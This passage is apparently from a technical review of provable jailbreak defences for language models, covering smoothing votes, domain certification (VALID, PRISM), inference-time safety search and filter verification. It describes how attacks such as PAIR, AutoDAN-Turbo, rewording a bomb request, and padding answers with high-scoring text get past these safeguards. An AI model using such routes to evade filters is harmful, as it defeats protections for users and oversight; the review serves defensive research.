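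A developer could avoid much of this loss by using the damaged copies only to decide whether to refuse, and answering accepted prompts from the full text. The remaining problem would be wrongful refusals, about which the experiments provide little evidence. The only tuning data the paper names is AdvBench, which contains no safe prompts, and exam questions rarely look dangerous. A large certified distance doesn't rule out wrongful refusals either, since a model that refused every damaged copy of every prompt would have the largest distance possible.

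The experiments also don't show how much the fine-tuning helped. Cheng and colleagues compare their system with the original model and other defences, but not with the same vote using a model without the fine-tuning. Fine-tuning could plausibly make a large difference, since the method depends on the model coping with missing words.

The reported running time is 1.95 seconds per prompt, compared with 0.85 for the undefended model. That time can hardly include processing 100,000 copies. The full set of certificates took about 450 hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips. Under the correct condition, certifying small distances takes far fewer copies. With 30% of tokens visible, certifying one changed token requires a refusal share above 80%, and 31 refusals out of 31 copies are enough to establish that at 99.9% confidence.

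### Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing

Ordinary models have trouble reading scrambled prompts, and training is one way to deal with that. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that repairs the prompts instead. It randomly changes characters or words in each copy of a prompt, then corrects the spelling, paraphrases, summarises or translates the result to turn it back into normal text. The model answers the repaired copies, and a majority vote decides whether to refuse. If the vote is to accept, the system answers the original prompt, so harmless users get an answer to what they wrote.

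The language model's weights stay the same, but the best version trains a small separate network to choose the repair for each prompt, rewarding it for stopping attacks and staying helpful. On Vicuna 7B, an open chat model, one attack succeeded 20% of the time when this network chose the repairs, compared with 36% when they were chosen at random.

The theorem concerns $\alpha$, the probability that a single repaired copy of an attack gets a refusal. If

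$$\alpha \ge \frac{1}{2} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{2N}}$$

then the vote refuses with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. With ten copies and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, $\alpha$ has to be at least 0.89. This comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which is cautious here, and the exact binomial sum shows that about 0.70 is enough. With two copies the formula requires $\alpha$ to be above 1, which is impossible, so the faster setting that Lin and colleagues recommend for saving time has no guarantee at that level.

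Neither version certifies a distance around a prompt. The theorem shows what voting achieves once $\alpha$ is known, but $\alpha$ depends on the attack, and a developer can't measure it for an attack that nobody has tried. Lin and colleagues argue that enough disruption will make $\alpha$ large, but they assume that refusals rise at no less than a fixed rate as disruption increases. An attacker could look for prompts where this assumption is false.

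The defence cut the GCG attack's success rate to between 0% and 1% on Vicuna, Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, all open models with about 7 billion weights. It was also tested on GPT-3.5-turbo. Each prompt took 7.7 seconds with ten copies, 1.6 seconds with two, and 0.7 seconds without the defence.

### A harmful request in new words

Suppose a user replaces "Tell me how to build a bomb" with "My grandfather blasted tree stumps with things from his shed. What would he have mixed?" The second request shares almost no words with the first.

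Erase-and-check's guarantee for the original request doesn't cover the rewritten one, because erasing tokens from the rewrite never produces the original, so the filter has to recognise the new wording by itself. The certificates from Chen and colleagues and from Cheng and colleagues don't apply either, since the rewrite changes many more tokens than they cover. SmoothLLM's certificate requires a fragile suffix, which this request doesn't have. Lin and colleagues' theorem doesn't depend on the wording, but it guarantees a refusal only if the model already refuses most of the repaired copies.

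If the filter or model recognises the rewritten request as harmful, a developer can compute a new certificate for it. That certificate would cover small changes to the new wording, and the next rewrite would need another one. An attacker can try any number of wordings, and Angell and colleagues showed that even ordinary rewording can matter a great deal. Whether the system catches a new wording therefore depends on how well the filter or model generalises from its training, and these methods prove nothing about how well it does so.

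Lin and colleagues' experiments give some idea of how often rewrites succeed. PAIR uses one language model to rewrite a request until another complies, and AutoDAN-Turbo combines several persuasion strategies. The table shows how often each attack succeeded and how often the model correctly followed instructions in a separate test with harmless prompts.

| Model and defence | PAIR | AutoDAN-Turbo | Instructions followed |
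|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, no defence | 98% | 80% | 38.1% |
| Vicuna, erase-and-check | 6% | 37% | 19.3% |
| Vicuna, SmoothLLM | 52% | 52% | 19.8% |
| Vicuna, Disrupt-and-Rectify | 20% | 38% | 36.7% |
| GPT-3.5, no defence | 56% | 64% | 63.2% |
| GPT-3.5, erase-and-check | 8% | 40% | 47.2% |
| GPT-3.5, SmoothLLM | 34% | 56% | 44.0% |
| GPT-3.5, Disrupt-and-Rectify | 12% | 31% | 61.2% |

All three defences help against rewritten requests, even though their certificates don't cover such requests. Erase-and-check stops PAIR best, but it also halves the share of instructions that Vicuna follows. In Kumar and colleagues' tests, it rejected only 2–3% of easy, safe prompts. Disrupt-and-Rectify best balances blocking attacks with following instructions, but it still lets through about a third of AutoDAN-Turbo's attacks on both models. All of these attacks targeted the undefended models. When PAIR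 targeted the defended version of Vicuna instead, its success rate rose to 60% against SmoothLLM, 22% against Disrupt-and-Rectify and 12% against erase-and-check.

The researchers mostly acknowledge the gap. Kumar and colleagues leave changes to the harmful request itself for future work, and *Towards Realistic Guarantees* does the same for changes that preserve meaning. The latter paper still argues that its certificate can cover PAIR with a higher $k$ or $\varepsilon$. However, scrambling a few characters rarely destroys the meaning of a fluent request, so PAIR's success rate levels off well above GCG's. If it levels off above the chosen $\varepsilon$, raising $k$ cannot make the certificate cover PAIR.

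Cheng and colleagues reply that their fine-tuning trains the model to rely on meaning spread across the whole prompt rather than on particular tokens. Their results against TAP and AutoDAN are consistent with this but don't prove anything about other rewrites.

Another approach defines the distance between prompts by meaning. Kumar and colleagues cite a method by Ye and colleagues that certifies text classifiers against any replacement of words with synonyms from a fixed list. This covers "construct a bomb" if the list pairs "construct" with "build", but not the example of the grandfather's shed. A list of every sentence that amounts to the same request would be as hard to complete as a definition of harm.

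## Provable limits on outputs and on filters

Certificates for altered prompts don't apply when someone makes a harmful request in entirely new words. Researchers have instead tried to limit what a system outputs, whatever the prompt, or to prove that a filter catches a whole region of harmful prompts. The output limits are valid, but they either cover one exact output wording at a time or depend on a learned harm judge. Attempts to verify filters have mostly failed, and they cover only the last step of the filter's calculation.

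### Domain certification

Many chatbots have a narrow job, such as answering health questions for a public health service. In *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) aim to guarantee that such a chatbot almost never gives an off-topic answer, such as a plan for tax fraud, even when someone designs a prompt to get one.

Their method, VALID, uses two models. A capable general model $L$ writes the answers. A much smaller model $G$, the guide, learns only from permitted material, such as medical answers. The guide never receives the prompt. It only calculates how probable the answer is as a piece of permitted text. The system works as follows:

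1. $L$ writes an answer $y$ of $N$ tokens to the prompt $x$.
2. The system accepts the answer if

$$\log_2 \frac{L(y \mid x)}{G(y)} \le kN$$

3. Otherwise it tries again, up to $T$ times in total, and then returns "Abstained".

The developer chooses $k$, which limits how much more probable an answer may be under $L$ than under the guide, measured in bits per token. A smaller $k$ makes the system stricter.

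The bound follows from the acceptance rule. The system can return $y$ only if $L(y \mid x)$ is at most $2^{kN} G(y)$. On any one try, the chance that $L$ writes $y$ is $L(y \mid x)$. So the chance that the system writes and accepts $y$ on that try is either zero or at most $2^{kN} G(y)$. With up to $T$ tries, the finished system $M$ satisfies

$$M(y \mid x) \le T \cdot 2^{kN} \cdot G(y)$$

The prompt doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so the bound holds for every prompt, including attacks that nobody has invented yet.

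Suppose that $k = 5$ and $T = 1$, and that the guide gives each token of a 20-token plan for tax fraud a probability of 1 in 1,024. Then $G(y) = 2^{-200}$ and $2^{kN} = 2^{100}$, so the system gives that exact plan with probability at most $2^{-100}$, or about $8 \times 10^{-31}$. Five tries would raise this bound to about $4 \times 10^{-30}$.

Under this rule, the system may reject a harmful answer because the prompt made it very likely, which is what attackers usually try to do. Emde and colleagues use the example "The cow drinks milk". If a user tells the model to repeat that sentence, it becomes almost certain under $L$, the ratio goes up, and the system may reject it. The same sentence could pass as an answer to "Which animal drinks milk?", because $L$ was less likely to choose it. The best an attacker can do for any particular wording of an answer is to raise its probability exactly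 to the limit.

### What VALID achieved

Emde and colleagues tested VALID on three subjects: Shakespeare's plays, computer science news and medical research questions. In the medical test, $L$ was Llama-3-8B and the guide had 184 million weights, less than a fortieth as many as $L$. They trained the guide on about 200,000 questions and answers from the PubMedQA dataset, and then on $L$'s answers to such questions. They used general-knowledge answers from the SQuAD dataset as the forbidden ones.

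They set $k$ so that the system wrongly rejected 10% of permitted answers. In all three subjects, 95% of the forbidden answers then had a bound below $10^{-10}$.

They also define a domain certificate, which is the largest bound for any forbidden answer. Since nobody can list every forbidden answer, they use the largest bound in a finite sample. In the medical domain, a certificate of $10^{-5}$ meant wrongly rejecting 15% of permitted answers with a single try. Allowing five tries roughly halved wrongful rejections at most settings, while multiplying the bound by only five.

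Usefulness fell as the certificate became stricter. The model scored 73.4% on the PubMedQA benchmark without a guide, 66.7% with a certificate of $10^{-5}$, and 47.7% with $10^{-10}$. Emde and colleagues scored each question by checking whether $L$ chose the correct option and whether the dataset's written answer would pass the guide, so these scores don't measure the quality of the system's own written answers.

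A maximum depends heavily on which answers are sampled. Emde and colleagues removed forbidden answers that could also be medical, such as "10 million people every year", and focused on answers of at least ten tokens. For computer science news, they replaced the maximum with the 99.99th percentile because some meaningless repetitive strings had the highest probabilities. These choices are sensible for an experiment, but a forbidden answer outside the sample can have a higher bound than any answer in it.

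### From one answer to a whole class

Many differently worded answers could help a person commit tax fraud, so to limit the chance of any forbidden answer, the developer has to add up the bounds for all of them. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that this sum is needed and that nobody can compute it, so they use the largest bound instead.

The difference can be as large as possible. In the earlier example, suppose that a prompt leads $L$ to write about tax fraud with 32 equally likely choices at each of the 20 positions, and that the guide gives every one of those tokens a probability of 1 in 1,024. There are $2^{100}$ such answers, and each has probability $2^{-100}$ under $L$, which is exactly the limit, so the system accepts all of them. The system therefore helps with tax fraud every time, even though the certificate of $8 \times 10^{-31}$ is correct for each answer.

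For all forbidden answers of length $N$ together, the bound is

$$\Pr(\text{forbidden answer of length } N \mid x) \le T \cdot 2^{kN} \cdot G(F_N)$$

where $G(F_N)$ is the total probability that the guide gives to those answers. With $k = 5$, the factor $2^{kN}$ is about $10^{30}$ for 20 tokens and $3 \times 10^{150}$ for 100 tokens. To bring the total for 100-token answers below one in a million, the guide would have to give all of them together less than $3 \times 10^{-157}$. If it gave them $10^{-100}$, which no test could distinguish from zero, the bound would still be vacuous.

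Emde and colleagues use the example of a service that handles ten requests a second and can tolerate giving one forbidden answer a year. They suggest a certificate of about $10^{-9}$. With about 315 million requests a year, this certificate limits each forbidden answer to an average of 0.3 appearances a year. If there are 1,000 forbidden answers and each reaches the limit, the total averages 315 appearances a year.

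A fixed cap on the ratio, like the one in conformal policy control, would solve the problem of the sum, because the chance of a forbidden answer in one try would be at most the cap times $G$'s total probability for the whole class. But a fixed cap would reject most long answers, as Emde and colleagues explain, because the ratio can grow with each token. If $L$ gives each token of a good answer a probability of 0.1 and $G$ gives it 0.05, the ratio is about 1,000 after ten tokens and about $10^{30}$ after 100.

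Because the rule averages over the whole answer, padding can also help an attacker. Suppose a user asks the model to put standard medical advice before the tax plan, and the guide gives each token of that advice a probability of 1 in 4. Each token of padding multiplies the bound by $2^5/4 = 8$. After 34 such tokens, the bound for the 20-token plan rises from $8 \times 10^{-31}$ to above 1.

Emde and colleagues discuss a similar attack, in which the user asks the model to repeat a string to which the guide assigns high probability and then explain how to build a bomb. They reply that the attacker can't see the guide's scores, and that the guide is extremely unlikely to produce bomb-making instructions because its training data contained none. Hiding the scores helps, but the second point is weaker because $L$ generates the answer and the guide only scores it.

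### A pretrained guide

Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLM Domain Certification with Pretrained Guide Models*, introduce PRISM, which takes a guide model pretrained on general text, Llama-3.2-1B, and fine-tunes it on about 20,000 medical answers and 20,000 answers on other subjects. VALID trains its guide only on permitted text, whereas PRISM also uses examples of answers that should score badly. PRISM keeps VALID's acceptance rule.

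Of the four training objectives tested, gradient ascent and a classifier worked best. Gradient ascent raises the probability of medical answers and lowers that of other answers. The classifier replaces the guide's probability with a single score for the whole answer. A version trained with DPO did slightly worse than VALID at $10^{-5}$. The table shows the accuracy on PubMedQA with each certificate.

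| Guide | No certificate | Certificate of $10^{-5}$ | Certificate of $10^{-10}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| VALID, tested by Emde and colleagues | 73.4% | 66.7% | 47.7% |
| VALID, tested by Zhang and colleagues | 72.5% | 31.8% | 0.4% |
| PRISM, gradient ascent | 72.5% | 65.5% | 45.1% |
| PRISM, classifier | 72.5% | 72.4% | 72.4% |

The two results for VALID are far apart, although Zhang and colleagues used the guide that its developers had released. The results probably differ because the two tests used different forbidden answers, and a single answer with a high bound can force a much stricter $k$. On a sample of real conversations with chatbots, VALID had to reject more than half of the permitted medical answers to get any bound below 1. The gradient-ascent and classifier versions got a bound below 1 while wrongly rejecting fewer than 20% of them.

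The classifier loses almost no accuracy, but unlike a language model's probabilities, its scores don't add up to 1 over all answers. The bound for one answer still holds, because its derivation only requires $G$ to be a positive score that depends on nothing but the answer. But if the classifier gives each of the $2^{100}$ wordings of the tax plan a score of $10^{-10}$, the scores add up to about $10^{20}$, even before multiplying by $2^{kN}$. The best guide for single answers is therefore even less useful for bounding a whole class.

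### Narrow assistants and general chatbots

VALID suits a medical assistant because most harmful requests are off-topic for it. Explosives recipes are very different from the guide's training data, so the guide gives them a very low probability. The assistant will also refuse poems and tax questions, but it doesn't need to answer those to be useful.

A general chatbot has to discuss chemistry, crime fiction and computer security, so its guide would have to learn from all three. Instructions for making an explosive use mostly the same words and grammar as instructions for a school experiment. If the guide gives each token of the harmful text an average probability of 1 in 10, then with $k = 5$ the bound grows by a factor of 3.2 per token and is never below 1. A better guide might allow a smaller $k$, but the guide would still have to make harmful text much less likely than permitted text on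 the same subject.

A medical assistant can do harm even when it stays on medical topics. Emde and colleagues say that VALID probably can't align a model, because a small guide often can't tell a sentence from a similar one with the opposite meaning. Zhang and colleagues tested this by having a language model write convincing explanations for wrong answers to medical questions. VALID's guide gave a randomly chosen correct answer a better score than a false one about 80% of the time. The rate was 92% for the classifier version of PRISM and 84% for Llama-3.2-1B without fine-tuning.

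Neither method can check whether an answer suits the question, because the guide doesn't receive the prompt. "Once a year" is a reasonable answer to someone who asks how often a tax report is due and bad advice for someone who asks how often to shower, but the guide gives it the same score in both cases. Developers can train $L$ to repeat the subject in its answers, so that the guide can score these two answers differently. This doesn't help with the nurse and the poisoner, because both would get the same explicit answer about a lethal dose.

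### "Almost surely safe" answers

Another way to limit outputs is to track harm while the model writes. Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, give each answer a safety budget $d$. A cost model, which serves as the harm judge, charges for harmful text as it appears. The remaining budget $z$ starts at $d$, and after each token with cost $c_t$ it becomes

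$$z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - c_t}{\gamma}$$

where $\gamma$ is slightly below 1 and makes later costs count for a little less. Ignoring $\gamma$, an answer with a budget of 10 and costs of 4 and 5 has 1 left. A further cost of 3 would take it below zero.

The system also has an ordinary objective, such as being helpful, expressed as a task cost to minimise. Ji and colleagues make this cost infinite whenever the remaining budget is zero or less. They prove that if a best policy (a rule for choosing each token) exists for the changed objective and its average cost is finite, it stays within the budget almost surely, meaning with probability 1.

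The proof is that if the policy exceeded the budget even once in a trillion answers, those answers would carry an infinite penalty, making the average penalty infinite too. A policy with a finite average therefore never exceeds the budget. The best policy can give some tokens a probability of exactly zero, so this doesn't contradict the argument that softmax makes every answer possible.

The theorem's condition is probably easy to meet, since a policy that always gives a short refusal would normally stay within the budget. But the theorem doesn't show how to find the best policy, and it guarantees only that the cost model's total stays below $d$. The cost model, which comes from Safe RLHF, makes mistakes, as in the earlier lock-picking example. If it assigns a low cost to a dangerous answer, the best policy can give that answer every time.

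### The search that runs in practice

InferenceGuard, the system by Ji and colleagues, searches among a language model's possible answers instead of computing the best policy, and it leaves the model's weights unchanged. It generates 128 continuations of 32 tokens each, scores them, keeps the best quarter and continues from those. A separate network of about 700 million weights, the critic, predicts whether each unfinished answer will end within the budget. If no continuation looks safe, the system tries once more, avoiding tokens it has already used at the same positions.

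This differs from the theorem in several ways. The search uses a large finite penalty instead of an infinite one. The critic can be wrong, and all the sampled continuations may be harmful. If the second attempt also finds no safe continuation, the program proceeds with the ones it has. The theory assumes that costs are never negative, but the average costs reported for InferenceGuard range from −0.63 to −2.96. With negative costs, harmless text can restore budget that a harmful passage used up.

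They tested the system on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset, using one model without safety training (Alpaca-7B) and one with it (Beaver-7B-v3). They mainly compared the system with best-of-N under the same budget rule.

| Model | Method | Answers within budget | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | No search | 29.5% | 1.1 |
| Alpaca-7B | Best of 500 | 65.7% | 145 |
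| Alpaca-7B | InferenceGuard with critic | 91.0% | 71 |
| Beaver-7B-v3 | No search | 75.9% | 1.2 |
| Beaver-7B-v3 | Best of 200 | 97.8% | 58 |
| Beaver-7B-v3 | InferenceGuard with critic | 100% | 39 |

These are large improvements, but a system that exceeds its budget on 9% of Alpaca's answers is not almost surely safe. The result for Beaver is consistent with the theorem's guarantee but doesn't establish it. Even if the dataset's 3,400 test prompts were independent and all stayed within budget, the failure rate could still be up to 0.09% at 95% confidence. For the earlier service with 4,000 harmful requests an hour, that would mean up to about 3.5 failures an hour.

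The same cost model also guides the search and scores the results, so the table would not show any failures the model misses. The experiments hint at this problem, because nonsensical answers can evidently satisfy the cost model. A method that chose tokens mainly by the cost model's score kept 98.4% of Beaver's answers within budget, but its sample answers are barely grammatical and it got almost no reward for helpfulness.

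The developer could close most of the gap between what the theorem guarantees and what the program does by adding a last step that returns a fixed refusal whenever the finished answer exceeds the budget. Every output would then be within the budget as measured by the cost model, as long as the refusal itself was. This step would need no theorem about optimal policies, and its value would depend entirely on the cost model. Melo and colleagues suggested replacing rejected outputs in a similar way. Ji and colleagues leave jailbreaks to future work.

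### Verifying a filter's last step

Erase-and-check and many other defences depend on a filter that recognises harmful prompts. Ball and colleagues' theorem shows that no fast filter works for every model, but a developer might still prove something about a particular filter. *Beyond Red-Teaming*, from May 2026, attempts this for three filters, one built from Llama-3.1-8B and the other two from the smaller, older language models BERT and GPT-2.

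Each filter turns a prompt into a list of numbers called the last hidden state. The final step multiplies each number $h_i$ by a weight $w_i$, adds the results and a constant $b$, and converts the total with the function $\sigma$ into a score between 0 and 1. The filter flags the prompt if the score is above a threshold $\tau$.

To define a region of harm, the researchers ran 10,000 known toxic examples through each filter and drew a box around their hidden states. The box gives each number a lowest value $l_i$ and a highest value $u_i$. The smallest total anywhere in the box is

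$$z_{\min} = b + \sum_i \min(w_i l_i,\; w_i u_i)$$

because each number contributes separately. A positive weight gives its smallest contribution at the lowest value, and a negative weight at the highest. The function $\sigma$ never falls as the total rises, so if $\sigma(z_{\min})$ is above $\tau$, the filter flags every point in the box. This is an exact proof, and it takes only one small calculation per number.

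All three filters failed at both thresholds tested, whether the researchers used one large box or several smaller ones around clusters of examples. In each case, some point in the specified region scored below the threshold.

That point may not correspond to any real prompt. Suppose a filter reads two numbers, with weights of 2 and −1, no constant and a threshold of 0.5. Two harmful prompts have hidden states (1, 0) and (3, 4). Both give a total of 2 and a score of 0.88, so the filter flags them. But the box around them also contains the corner (1, 4), where the total is −2 and the score is 0.12, so the certificate fails even if no prompt ever produces that hidden state. The researchers rotate each box to fit the data more closely, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. They also can't convert a failing point back into text.

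In these experiments, however, some real prompts failed too. Among the 10,000 toxic examples, the lowest scores were 0.070 for BERT, 0.002 for GPT-2 and 0.003 for Llama, all far below their thresholds. A single box containing all the examples was therefore certain to fail, whatever its corners contained. The Llama filter had caught all 100 harmful examples in an earlier test, which is consistent with a miss rate of up to 3% at 95% confidence.

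A successful box would also have left out many harmful inputs. For Llama, a single box contained 23% of the harmful examples that the researchers had held back when drawing it, and several smaller boxes together contained at most 28%. The examples were all toxic language, so the boxes were not built to cover requests about weapons or fraud.

### What 55%, 90% and 80% mean

Since the boxes failed, *Beyond Red-Teaming* also describes the harmful hidden states with one or more multidimensional bell curves. The filter's final sum turns a bell curve over hidden states into a bell curve over totals, so it is easy to calculate how much of that curve lies above the threshold. For a single curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, the share is

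$$1 - \Phi\left(\frac{\ln\frac{\tau}{1-\tau} - \mu}{s}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With several curves, the researchers take a weighted average. The table compares this calculated coverage with the share of 100 harmful test examples that each filter caught. The balanced threshold is the one that best trades missed harm against false alarms.

| Filter | Balanced threshold | Coverage of the fitted curves | Harmful test examples caught |
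|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.48 | 55% | 86% |
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 90% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 80% | 100% |

A coverage of 90% means that a hidden state drawn at random from the fitted curves has a 90% chance of scoring above the threshold. Nobody has shown that real hidden states follow those curves, so this does not prove that the filter catches 90% of harmful prompts. The large differences for BERT and Llama suggest that the curves fit poorly, though 100 examples from the same dataset are a small sample. For Llama, the researchers had to ignore correlations between the numbers in a hidden state, because estimating them all would have taken far more data. A Clopper–Pearson interval from a large random sample would bound the detection rate without assuming anything about the curves.

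A lower threshold raised coverage to 100% for BERT and 98% for GPT-2, but it also increased false alarms on 100 harmless examples from 6 to 59 for BERT and from 25 to 83 for GPT-2. Llama's two thresholds were the same.

The proof also starts from the hidden state, so it doesn't establish which prompts lead there. A developer can check any single prompt by running the filter and reading the score. A certified box would add something only if the developer could show that a whole set of prompts, such as every rewording of a request, ends up inside it, which requires a proof about the rest of the network.

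### Proofs about whole networks

A common way to prove something about a network for many inputs at once is to track ranges. The developer starts with the lowest and highest value of each input number, then calculates a range for every number in each layer through to the output. The final range is guaranteed to contain every possible result, but it is often far too wide because the method doesn't track how the numbers are related. For example, if $u$ lies between 0 and 1, then $u - u$ is always 0, but the method gives a range from −1 to 1.

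Any excess width in the bounds carries over from one layer to the next. If every layer doubled it, 32 layers would multiply it by about 4 billion. Attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from different tokens, makes this worse because it multiplies uncertain numbers together. More careful methods track some of the relationships between these numbers, but *Beyond Red-Teaming* reports that for language their bounds still become too loose to be informative. Exact methods avoid this looseness but take too long on deep transformers.

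A proof can be shorter and tighter if it uses an explanation of how the network works. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), using 151 very small transformers they had trained to find the largest number in a short list. A developer can prove such a model's accuracy by running it on every list, but the number of lists grows quickly with their length. With 64 possible numbers, there are about 17 million lists of four and $10^{18}$ lists of ten.

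Gross and colleagues used 102 computer-assisted proof strategies to prove lower bounds on the network's accuracy. The strategies relied on different amounts of understanding of the network. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding, and more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds. The main obstacle was the part of the weights that no explanation covered, because a proof has to allow for the worst effect of each leftover error, and these allowances add up.

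The task of finding the largest number also has an exactly defined correct answer. For refusal, a developer would need a comparably exact definition of harm and an explanation of how a model with billions of weights recognises it.
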